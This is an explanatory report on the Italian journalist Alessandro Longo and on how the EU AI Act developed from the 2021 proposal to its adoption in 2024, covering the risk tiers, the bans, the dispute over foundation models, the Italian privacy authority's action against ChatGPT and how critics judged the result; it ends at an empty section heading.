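# Alessandro Longo's reporting on the EU AI Act, from proposal to adoption

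## Alessandro Longo, his publications and the law he covered

Alessandro Longo, born in Taranto in 1976, is an Italian journalist who writes about technology and technology policy. He contributes to two national newspapers, la Repubblica and Il Sole 24 Ore, and edits Agendadigitale.eu, an online magazine on the digitisation of Italy. He was its editor throughout the making of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It classifies uses of AI by their risk to people, bans a few and sets conditions on others.

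No article on the AI Act signed by Longo was available to read for any stage: the 2021 proposal, the positions that governments and Parliament took in 2022 and 2023, the December 2023 deal or the 2024 votes. The text of his 2020 book on AI was also unavailable. He may well have written about the law often, since he has more than a thousand articles in la Repubblica alone, and the two newspapers' archives are the obvious place to look. His opinion of the bans and the compromises will remain unknown until someone finds the signed articles, and other people's articles in his magazine cannot substitute for them.

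### Where he writes

Longo has covered digital matters for Italian newspapers since 2003. The International Journalism Festival's *Alessandro Longo*, a speaker profile for the yearly event in Perugia, lists his subjects as telecommunications, the digital agenda, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, privacy and digital public administration. Putting telecommunications first fits his career, since his 2005 book explained how to make free or nearly free phone calls over the internet. He also appears as an expert on radio and television, including the Tg1 news bulletin and the satirical show Striscia la Notizia. Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, so this one is probably reliable on dates and posts, but less so where it calls Agendadigitale.eu the reference magazine for its field.

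He has edited that magazine since 2012, the year the Italian government set up a "digital agenda", a programme for broadband, online public services and digital skills that followed a European one of 2010. The magazine covers the programme and many related subjects, including data protection and AI. Its natural readers are officials, company lawyers, managers and academics who deal with these subjects at work. The publisher, Digital360, is a Milan company that also sells consulting and marketing services to businesses, which is relevant to articles about what firms must do to comply with a new law.

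Since 2018 Longo has also edited Cybersecurity360.it, which has a narrower readership of security managers and data protection officers. He started at a good time, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, began to apply that May and many Italian organisations needed to know what it required.

The two newspapers have a wider readership. La Repubblica is a general daily, founded in Rome in 1976, whose readers would mostly encounter the AI Act as citizens whom a camera might recognise or an algorithm might refuse a loan. Il Sole 24 Ore is the financial daily of Confindustria, the Italian employers' federation. Many of its readers run or advise companies that have to obey the law, and they want to know its deadlines and obligations. Trade associations also provide this information directly. AssoSoftware (2025), which represents Italian software producers, published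 a paper of more than fifty pages on the Act, with a chapter on when each part applies and how firms must adapt systems already on the market. Longo's articles in the two newspapers may therefore stress quite different things, even on the same day and about the same vote, without any change in his views.

### Reporter, commentator, editor

Longo works as a reporter, a commentator and an editor, and these roles overlap. As a reporter, he sets out what a law contains or what a minister or company has said, and the opinions in the piece are mostly those of the people he quotes. As a commentator, he argues in his own name. As an editor, he decides what others write about and whether to publish it. Italian newspapers often mix analysis and news under one byline, so even a signed article needs careful reading. When Longo relays the Commission's case for a ban, for example, that is not evidence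 that he agrees with it.

Agendadigitale.eu (2023) lists Longo as *direttore responsabile* of its journal, alongside two scientific directors, and Agendadigitale.eu (2025) gives him the same title. Italian press law requires every registered periodical to have a *direttore responsabile*, who answers in court for failing to prevent offences in what it publishes. The title therefore makes Longo accountable for a guest's article, even though he didn't write it and may not share its view.

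The magazine's earliest coverage of the AI Act shows why this matters. On 30 April 2021, nine days after the Commission published its proposal, Agendadigitale.eu ran a piece by two of the officials responsible for it. Roberto Viola was director-general of DG Connect, the Commission department for digital policy, and Lucilla Sioli was its director for artificial intelligence and digital industry. Sioli and Viola (2021), in *European Commission*, presented the regulation as part of a wider set of European and global rules. The headline referred to "the true strength of our AI Regulation", with "our" meaning the Commission's. The piece was useful to Italian readers because the law's sponsors were explaining it almost immediately in a specialist magazine, but it was also advocacy by people who wanted the law passed. Longo, as editor, gave them the space, but the article doesn't show what he thought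 of their argument.

Most guests are academics. Besides the website, the magazine publishes *I Quaderni di Agendadigitale.eu*, a free journal that appears every four months. Would-be contributors first agree with the editors on a subject and a length, usually 6,000 to 20,000 characters. Agendadigitale.eu's *Speciale*, an issue devoted to AI, has twelve contributions, mostly by philosophers, engineers and social scientists, on subjects such as artificial consciousness, conversation with ChatGPT and the use of AI at school. Longo wrote none of them, and none of the titles refers to the AI Act.

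The journal's reviewers include Giuseppe D'Acquisto of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and five people from Agcom, the communications regulator. Franco Pizzetti, who chaired the Garante until 2012, is also a reviewer and sits on the journal's scientific committee. They bring expertise that few magazines could match, but they also put the publication close to the institutions it covers, which matters to readers looking for an outsider's view of Italian regulators.

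A search by surname can confuse Alessandro Longo, the journalist, with two other people. Erik Longo is a law professor who also writes on digital regulation, and Mariano Longo, of the University of Salento, is on the scientific committee of the *Quaderni*.

### The book with Guido Scorza

Longo wrote his book on AI with the lawyer Guido Scorza. Mondadori published it in 2020, and a second edition followed in 2021. The festival's profile describes it as a manual that several universities have adopted, but names only Longo as its author. The biographical note in *AI Act*, Scorza and Massimi's later guide to the finished law, gives the book's full title, which translates as "Artificial intelligence, the impact on our lives, rights and freedoms".

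Longo's book, which has "rights" and "freedoms" in its title, came out before the AI Act was proposed. The Commission had already floated special rules for high-risk AI in a white paper, a consultation document, in February 2020. The main European rules on automated decisions were then those of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made by machine alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The book's title is not enough to tell which rules Longo wanted, or how strict.

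Scorza, Longo's co-author, had been legal adviser to Italy's innovation minister and had handled national and European regulation for the prime minister's digital transformation team. In July 2020 the Italian parliament elected him to the four-member board of the Garante. He was therefore one of the people who decided the authority's action against ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, at the height of the negotiations over the Act. Any article by Longo on that decision would be about a body on which his co-author sat.

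The Garante also had an interest in the AI Act. Each member state had to choose authorities to enforce it, and in March 2024 the Garante proposed itself to the Italian parliament and government. Italy's 2025 AI law instead gave the main roles to two government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity. Nothing suggests that the connection distorted Longo's journalism. Specialist reporters often write with their sources, and this can produce better-informed articles. Readers should still know of the connection, particularly when a piece praises the Garante or argues for giving it more power.

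### How the EU made the Act

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that directly binds people and companies in every member state, whereas a directive needs a national law to carry it out. It went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must approve the same text.

Only the Commission can start the process, by publishing a proposal. Parliament and the Council then work on it separately. In Parliament, committees draft amendments and the full chamber votes on a negotiating position. In the Council, national officials go through the text article by article until ministers can agree on a common version, called a general approach. For a law like this one, the Council needs a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. This gives large countries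 a lot of influence, because four states that together hold more than 35 per cent of the population can block a text.

By then there are three versions of the law, and the institutions reconcile them in trilogues. *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, a briefing from Italy's lower house, the Camera dei deputati, defines these as negotiations in which representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission agree on the text that the two legislators will then vote on. The treaties do not provide for trilogues, which take place behind closed doors. This makes them harder for journalists to cover than a proposal, which is public from the first day. Reporters depend on leaks and on briefings from participants, who each have a reason to present the result as a victory. When negotiators announced their deal on the AI Act in December 2023, they did not release a full text, and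 one leaked only in late January 2024, so any judgement of the deal in the weeks between, by Longo or anyone else, relied on summaries.

A trilogue deal is provisional. National ambassadors then endorse it for the Council, Parliament votes on it, lawyers and translators correct the wording in all the official languages, and ministers give final approval. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to adoption.

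| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal after a three-day session |
| 2 February 2024 | The member states' ambassadors endorse the text |
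| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts it |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes it in its Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The European elections due in June 2024 explain much of the pace of the last few months. According to the Camera dei deputati's briefing, the institutions meant to finish before the parliamentary term ended. An unfinished text would have passed to a new Parliament, perhaps with different priorities. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release of that day, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

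After entering into force, the law applied in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, from August 2025, with later dates for most of the rest. The legislators have since taken up changes to the law. According to the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament adopted its position on an amending regulation on 16 June 2026, about seven months after the Commission proposed the regulation.

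### The risk tiers

The Act classifies uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *Legge sull'IA* describes it as a set of risk-based rules on specific uses of AI, for those who develop the technology and those who use it in their work. The law therefore treats face recognition that unlocks its owner's phone very differently from face recognition that picks strangers out of a crowd for the police, even though the two may share most of their code.

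There are four tiers:

- **Prohibited practices** are uses that Article 5 of the Act bans because legislators judged the danger to people unacceptable, though some of the bans have exceptions.
- **High-risk systems** may go on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.
- **Systems with transparency duties** are permitted as long as people learn that they are dealing with a machine, or that a machine made what they are looking at.
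- **Minimal-risk systems**, such as spam filters, make up the great majority and face no special requirements under this scheme.

Italian public bodies have adopted this vocabulary in their own briefings. In *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale*, a note for the regional council of Umbria, Carlone (2025) likewise starts from "unacceptable risk" and describes the Act's purpose as a balance between innovation and protection. General-purpose models fit the scheme badly because nobody can know in advance all the ways people will use them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models, but the final Act gives them their own chapter.

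## The 2021 proposal: risk tiers and prohibited uses

Around 21 April 2021, the day the Commission presented its proposal, Longo published "Mala innovazione: se bisogna fermarsi per salvare l'umano" (roughly "Bad innovation: when we have to stop to save what is human") in Agendadigitale.eu. Only its last lines are available. Antonio Iacono, a reader, copied them on 23 April to the mailing list of Nexa, a research centre on the internet and society at Turin's Politecnico, and they are preserved in Maurizio Lana's reply, *Mala innovazione*.

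Longo wrote that people sometimes have to stop so-called innovation, or at least pause it, to consider whether it is good and how to make it human. He added that more and more AI experts were saying this and that the idea was implicit in the "EU Regulation" itself. He did not consider something that sets society back to be innovation, and he wanted protection for the users of a technology and for workers, "on whose rights we cannot afford steps backwards".

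Given the date, he almost certainly meant the AI proposal. He evidently welcomed it as support for caution, but the passage doesn't mention the tiers, the bans or the police, so it's unclear whether he thought the proposal was strict enough.

The passage also makes the proposal sound more drastic than it was. The Commission wanted to ban four practices and make companies check certain other systems before selling them, but it did not propose a general pause. The simplification is harmless at the end of an opinion piece, though a reader who knew nothing else about the law would have expected too much of it.

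### The tiers, with an example

Numerico (2021), in *Intelligenza Artificiale, potenzialità e limiti del regolamento Ue*, traced the proposal back to ethical guidelines of 2019 and the white paper of 2020, and counted four levels of risk. The Commission's explanatory memorandum listed three, because it put everything below high risk into one group. The four-level count is more useful because only some of the systems in that group had to meet transparency duties.

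The proposal classed a system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it appeared on a list in Annex III. The list covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts.

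Suppose a furniture company buys three programs. One ranks job applicants' CVs, another answers customers' questions on the company's website, and the third filters spam.

The CV program would be high-risk, because Annex III expressly named software for screening job applications. Most of the duties would fall on its maker. Before selling it, the maker would have to:

- set up a system for managing risks
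- train the program on relevant and representative data
- write technical documentation and instructions
- make the program keep logs
- design it so that a person could oversee it and override its results
- meet standards of accuracy and security

The maker would then assess the program against these requirements, attach the CE mark (the label for products that meet EU rules) and register the program in a public EU database. No outside body would have to examine it first. After the sale, the maker would have to monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

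The furniture company would have fewer duties. It would have to follow the instructions, watch for problems, keep the logs and make sure any data it fed in was relevant. The proposal did not require the company to tell applicants that software had ranked them, and it gave rejected applicants no right to complain to an authority.

Longo was right to connect the proposal with workers' interests, because the same entry in Annex III covered software for promoting, dismissing and monitoring employees. But the proposal protected workers only indirectly, through the duties of manufacturers and employers, and gave them no new rights they could use themselves.

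The only requirement for the chatbot would be to let customers know that they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious. If the company also used it to interview job applicants and score their answers, the chatbot would become high-risk, and the transparency requirement would still apply. A system can therefore fall into more than one tier, so the popular picture of the tiers as a pyramid, with each system on a single level, is slightly misleading.

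The proposal would impose no duties on the spam filter's maker, who could still sign up to a voluntary code of conduct. The Commission's definition of AI was very broad, covering machine learning, systems of logical rules and ordinary statistical methods. It therefore included software that might not seem to be AI, such as the filter. This breadth made no practical difference for the filter, but it mattered a lot for the CV program, because even a simple statistical formula for ranking candidates could bring the full set of high-risk duties. Contissa, Galli and colleagues (2021) analysed the proposal from the standpoint of both computing and law in *Il regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale*, and the definition is a good example of why both are necessary.

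### The four bans

Article 5 of the proposal prohibited four practices:

- **Subliminal manipulation:** techniques that work below a person's awareness and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
- **Exploiting vulnerable groups:** taking advantage of people's age or disability to distort their behaviour, again with physical or psychological harm as the likely result.
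- **Social scoring by public authorities:** rating people's trustworthiness over time from their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.
- **Live remote biometric identification by police:** identifying people at a distance in publicly accessible places, as it happens, for law enforcement.

All four bans were narrower than their short names suggest. The second ban would not apply to a program that persuaded confused elderly people to spend their savings unless someone could show psychological harm, because financial loss alone did not count. Private companies could run social scoring systems. Police could use face recognition on recorded footage, subject only to the high-risk rules and existing law.

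The ban on police use of live identification also had three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children. They could use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. And they could use it to find or identify suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

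The last exception was by far the widest. The proposal took its list of crimes from the European arrest warrant, whose 32 categories include murder and terrorism. Tiani (2021), in slides on the European position on face recognition, pointed out that they also include organised theft, fraud, counterfeiting money and corruption. Readers told only that the police could use the technology for "serious crimes" would probably not think of fraud.

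As Tiani explained, the safeguards required police to first weigh the seriousness of the situation against the risk to fundamental rights, and to limit the use of live identification in time and place. They would need a judge's permission in advance, or afterwards in an emergency. The proposal also accepted permission from an independent administrative authority. Each member state would decide whether to allow live identification and for which of the crimes, and police could not use it unless their national parliament acted to allow it.

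A company that broke a ban would risk a fine of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €120 million. Makers of high-risk systems who broke the rules on data would face the same limits. Most other breaches would carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent, the same as the top fines under the GDPR. Giving authorities false information would carry a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent.

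Each country could decide whether these fines applied to its own public bodies, and two of the four bans were aimed at such bodies. A government could in theory have broken the ban on social scoring without being fined, though a court might still have stopped it.

### The Commission's case in Longo's magazine

On 30 April, Longo's magazine published a long article by Sioli and Viola defending the Commission's proposal. They argued that the rules would help European business, because people would buy more AI if they trusted it and start-ups that followed the rules would have an advantage abroad. The Commission had listed the high-risk uses so that developers would know which rules applied to them. It also offered start-ups "sandboxes", in which they could try out products under a regulator's supervision, and about €1 billion a year in funding for AI.

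They stressed that the law would regulate less than 10 per cent of current AI applications, and that those would have to meet only five requirements, with "a third party control". This was the most favourable way to describe the proposal. The Commission's impact assessment had used a range of 5 to 15 per cent. Counted by article, the proposal had seven requirements, not including registration, monitoring and other obligations. Most systems on the Annex III list, including the CV program, would not have needed a third party's approval, because their makers could do the assessment themselves.

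Sioli and Viola were more informative on product law, which they thought commentators had neglected. EU rules for some products, such as medical devices, set general principles and leave the details to technical standards. The AI requirements would apply directly to these products. Rules for cars and aircraft are far more detailed, and the requirements would apply there only after the Commission had revised each sector's rules. This distinction, missing from most summaries of the bans, could have been useful to manufacturers who read the magazine.

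On face recognition, they presented the proposal as a balance between those who wanted more of it for security and the civil rights groups that wanted none. They also rejected the charge that the Commission had failed to prohibit mass surveillance. The charge arose from a draft that Politico had obtained about a week before the proposal. According to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, the site of the comedian who co-founded the Five Star Movement, the draft would have banned "indiscriminate surveillance", including the tracking of people online and in physical places. The final proposal did not include this ban.

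Sioli and Viola replied that many national constitutions and the GDPR already prohibited mass surveillance, and that the new wording merely made the role of AI clearer. The GDPR was a poor example, because police work falls under a separate EU directive. But existing law did restrain the police in Italy. The interior ministry wanted to use Sari Real Time, a live face recognition system, but five days before the proposal the Garante published an opinion against it on the ground that no Italian law provided a proper basis for it.

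But parliament could have passed such a law the following year. An EU ban would have been harder to get round, since a regulation overrides national law, and this is the best reason to think the Commission gave something up. It probably gave up little, because the leaked draft also exempted public authorities acting for public security.

Nobody in the article put these objections to Sioli and Viola, and the civil rights groups appear only in the officials' descriptions. The magazine should have included a critic alongside the officials. Longo is not known to have signed or published any criticism of the proposal in those weeks.

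### Criticism elsewhere in the Italian press

Pieranni (2021) was more critical in *Sorveglianza digitale. La Ue deve fare di più*, an article for the weekly L'Espresso. He welcomed the proposal as a first step and thought it showed that European politicians had understood how much these technologies affect daily life, but he wanted a ban on mass biometric surveillance. The Commission's exceptions are hard to reconcile with such a ban, because a camera used to find one suspect has to scan the face of everyone who walks past.

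In an analysis for Il Sole 24 Ore on 22 April, *Il difficile equilibrio tra innovazione e tutela dei diritti*, Longo's colleague De Biase (2021) asked whether the EU was right to believe that its digital rules guide innovation instead of holding it back. He thought that rules could do this if they came from foresight and real competence, and that one test would be how well they served the Union's wider strategy. Sioli and Viola made a less cautious version of this argument a week later. In April 2021 there was no evidence either way, since no company had yet had to comply.

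The Camera dei deputati's *Legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2021), a November briefing by the Italian parliament's researchers, also singled out remote biometric identification among the uses that the proposal would restrict.

### The Council's version

The governments took until 6 December 2022 to agree on their own version. They kept the tiers and the four bans but changed the scope of both.

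| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods | Machine learning and logic-based methods |
| Ban on social scoring | Public authorities | Public authorities and private companies |
| Ban on exploiting vulnerable people | Age or disability | Also social or economic situation |
| Crimes for which police may seek suspects by live identification | Arrest warrant list, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Also other crimes with a maximum of at least five years |
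| Exemption for state security | Exclusively military systems | Military, defence and national security |
| Top fine for a small company | €30 million or 6 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | 3 per cent of turnover |

Governments extended two bans that would mostly affect companies, while giving their own police and security services more freedom. This is not surprising, since interior ministries have a say in the Council's position. Maximum fines fell for small companies. For a firm with a turnover of €5 million, the theoretical maximum dropped from €30 million to €150,000.

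The Council also narrowed the high-risk tier. A system on the Annex III list would not count as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. The maker of the CV program could have tried to argue this if recruiters still read every application. The argument would have been weak if the program's ranking decided which applications they read first, but makers would have made the initial assessment themselves.

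In July 2022, Longo's magazine published Severino (2022), *IA, Severino*, in which Paola Severino, a criminal lawyer and former justice minister, presented a collection of essays on the politics, economics and law of AI. The headline called for "adequate and effective" rules.

The Council's version also included a short set of provisions on general-purpose AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.

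## From ChatGPT to adoption: the compromises of 2023 and 2024

Less than four months after the Council settled its position, Italy became the first Western country to restrict ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data until it complied with privacy law. The order took effect immediately, according to the authority's statement the next day in VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023).

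No signed article by Longo on the case, or on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, has been found. He probably wrote about the case, since the International Journalism Festival says he contributes every week to la Repubblica and Il Sole 24 Ore.

### The Garante and ChatGPT

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the investigation began with press reports of a bug on 20 March. The bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, and the authority saw no legal basis for gathering so much data to train a model. It further objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

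The order covered only data, but OpenAI responded by blocking access to the website in Italy. Its managers met the Garante on 5 April. Over the next two days the company wrote to offer cooperation and ask the authority to lift the order, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions, most of them by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April. The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante decided on a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

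Both camps in the AI Act negotiations could have used this case. Opponents of new rules for models could argue that an existing law, the GDPR, had changed a powerful company's behaviour in four weeks. But the Garante could act only because personal data was involved. The GDPR gave it no power to ask, for example, whether a model could help someone write malware or whether OpenAI had tested for that before release. One national authority had also improvised conditions for a product on sale across the EU. The case probably supports those who wanted specific rules.

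### Parliament's position

Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 went much further than the Council's on foundation models and police use of biometrics, the two questions that would dominate the autumn negotiations.

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's text would require developers of these models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation and register the models in an EU database. Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

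Parliament removed all three exceptions that would have let police use live biometric identification in public places. It also added bans on several practices that the Commission had proposed to allow, including collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, steered the text through Parliament. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, Benifei (2025) described the choice of binding law as a way to reaffirm a European model of government based on fundamental rights, legal certainty and democratic transparency. This argument supports binding rules in general but doesn't settle whether they should apply to models or only to their uses.

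### The dispute over foundation models

The question of how to regulate foundation models nearly prevented the law's adoption. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, called it one of the most contentious issues in the negotiation and traced the trouble to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had not specifically dealt with such models. By late October 2023 negotiators were close to agreeing on two tiers of rules, with some duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy then objected, and on 10 November Parliament's representatives left a meeting early in protest.

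The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper later that month, and Digital Watch reported its main points in *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. The governments opposed "untested norms" for foundation models and rejected the two-tier approach. Instead they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles the G7 was developing in its Hiroshima process.

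The mandatory part was the model card, which every developer would have to publish to describe its model's capabilities and limits. Industry best practice would determine the contents, which might include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of tests for bias and security. There would be no penalties at first, though governments could introduce them later if companies kept breaking the codes.

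The governments made a serious argument that the risk lay in applications, not in the technology itself, which was consistent with the Act's classification of AI by use. The same model might summarise football reports in one product and rank job applicants in another, and the second use would already be high-risk. Methods for testing models were also immature in 2023. Detailed legal duties might have forced companies to run tests from which regulators learned very little, and big American companies could have afforded this more easily than Mistral in France or Aleph Alpha in Germany. Italy had no developer of comparable prominence, so its commercial interest is harder to see.

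Parliament's best argument is that companies building on other people's models need information from their suppliers to obey the law. Suppose a company builds a CV-ranking program on a model from OpenAI. The company has to show that its data is suitable and its results are accurate, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's training data or retrain the model. If the model favours men's CVs, the same fault may turn up in hundreds of programs, and only OpenAI can correct it at the source. A voluntary code would leave each small company to negotiate with a much larger supplier for the information it needs.

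Parliament had the better case on documentation, because a company cannot comply with rules about a component it knows nothing about. The three governments were more convincing on testing, but their plan was weak on enforcement, since a company could have published an uninformative model card without immediate penalty.

### The December deal on models

The final negotiations began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ran for 22 hours before a break. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported that negotiators resolved the question of models in that first stretch, and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed despite pressure from the three governments.

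The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" and has the two tiers that the governments had opposed. Every developer of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act uses this term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health or security. Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and cyberattack.

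The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is 6 times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the adjustments.

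Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. In December 2023, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra exceeded it, but dozens of models have done so since.

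The main advantage of using the number of operations is that it is easy to estimate before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. The Act partly allows for this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself.

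Agence Europe was mostly right about who had won, since the duties are binding and the Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the three governments got more than the headlines suggested. The lower tier mostly requires paperwork, and the open-source exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first models openly. The Act also kept codes, as "codes of practice" that developers can follow to show they are complying.

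The Italian government welcomed the deal despite its position in the November paper. The day after the agreement, industry minister Adolfo Urso and Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation, described it as "a significant step" for AI in Italy and the EU, while also calling for balance, according to ANSA's *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023).

### Police, biometrics and the final bans

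Negotiators spent most of the remaining time on policing. Baccini (2023), in *The world's first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses*, reported that the whole session lasted 36 hours and described the rules on live biometric identification as a concession to the police. Parliament gave up its complete ban in return for a longer list of prohibited practices and tighter conditions.

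| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Biometric identification from recordings | Banned, except for serious crimes and with a judge's permission | High-risk; police usually need permission from a judge or an independent authority |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
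| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Banned if based on profiling, location or past offences | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV | Banned | Banned |
| Top fine | €40 million or 7 per cent of turnover | €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover |

The final Act also bans using biometric data to infer people's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It keeps the original bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring. The ban on social scoring now covers private companies, as the Council had wanted.

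The three exceptions for live identification resemble those of 2021. The biggest improvement is in the exception for finding suspects, which covers 16 types of crime instead of the 32 categories in the European arrest warrant, and applies only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The list still includes murder, rape, terrorism, drug trafficking and environmental crime, but no longer includes fraud, corruption or counterfeiting.

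Suppose police in Milan want to find a murder suspect with live cameras at the central station. Italy must first have a law that allows this. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority for a particular place and period. In an emergency they can start first, but must request permission within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may not arrest someone based on a computer match alone.

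These constraints are real and much better than those in the proposal. But the cameras would still scan every passenger, so anyone who objected to that in 2021 had the same reason to object in 2024. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a security service's system qualifies.

The final Act raised some maximum fines and lowered others. For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum for breaking a ban rose from €120 million in the proposal to €140 million. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules on data fell from €120 million to €60 million, because the final Act no longer puts those breaches in the top category. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €350,000, even for breaking a ban.

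### The votes of 2024

France remained unhappy with the deal and kept pressing for changes in January. Briganti (2024), in *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, reported that the text "appeared to teeter", since the French government's priority was to keep Europe from falling behind in AI development. But the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February. France needed other countries to help block the text, and had little chance of getting enough of them once Germany had agreed to support the deal.

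At the end of that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. The deal embarrassed anyone who had defended lighter rules as a way to keep Europe independent of American technology. It doesn't refute the argument about costs, since a small developer may need a rich partner because it cannot pay for everything itself.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March with 523 votes in favour, as Prima Pagina News' *Pe* (2024) reported the same day. That was 24 more votes than in June 2023, even though Parliament had since given up its complete ban on live identification. The Council's adoption on 21 May was a formality.

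### How others judged the result

The harshest criticism came from human rights campaigners. In *The EU AI Act* (2024), a statement issued on the day of Parliament's vote, they called the law an "unambitious piece of product safety legislation" and blamed lobbying by industry and police for its loopholes. Amnesty International had condemned the December deal for failing to ban live face recognition outright. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought the deal relied too much on companies' goodwill and left many everyday products, such as virtual assistants, with too few rules.

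Industry considered the same deal too strict. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's response, *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), repeated the three governments' argument that the law should regulate uses, not technology. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said that the "last-minute" addition of rules for foundation models had turned this approach "on its head". She exaggerated, because the law kept its tiers for uses and added the new rules alongside them. "Last-minute" was also unfair, because Parliament had voted for such rules six months earlier.

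Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) were more interested in whether anyone could apply the law. They wrote *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA* for the Osservatorio CPI, a public finance research centre at Milan's Catholic University. They had no doubt that AI needed some regulation, even though nobody knew what it would be able to do in six months or three years. But they found the Act's text long, tortuous and extremely hard to interpret. They compared it to a *legge delega*, an Italian law in which parliament sets out principles and leaves the government to write the rules.

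The comparison is apt. The Act, for instance, requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems but leaves what this means for a particular product to be defined in technical standards. Later events have supported this criticism more than any of the others.

Longo's test in 2021 was whether innovation protected users and workers, and by that test the final Act improves on the proposal. The European Parliament's *Il Parlamento europeo approva la legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024) highlighted consumers' new rights to complain and to receive explanations. An applicant rejected with the help of a CV-ranking program can ask what part the program played. The employer must tell applicants that it is using such a program, and must tell staff before it introduces a high-risk system at work. The program's maker cannot avoid the high-risk tier by calling the ranking a mere aid to recruiters,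 because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. It is unknown whether Longo gave the legislators credit for any of this.

### The compromises since 2024

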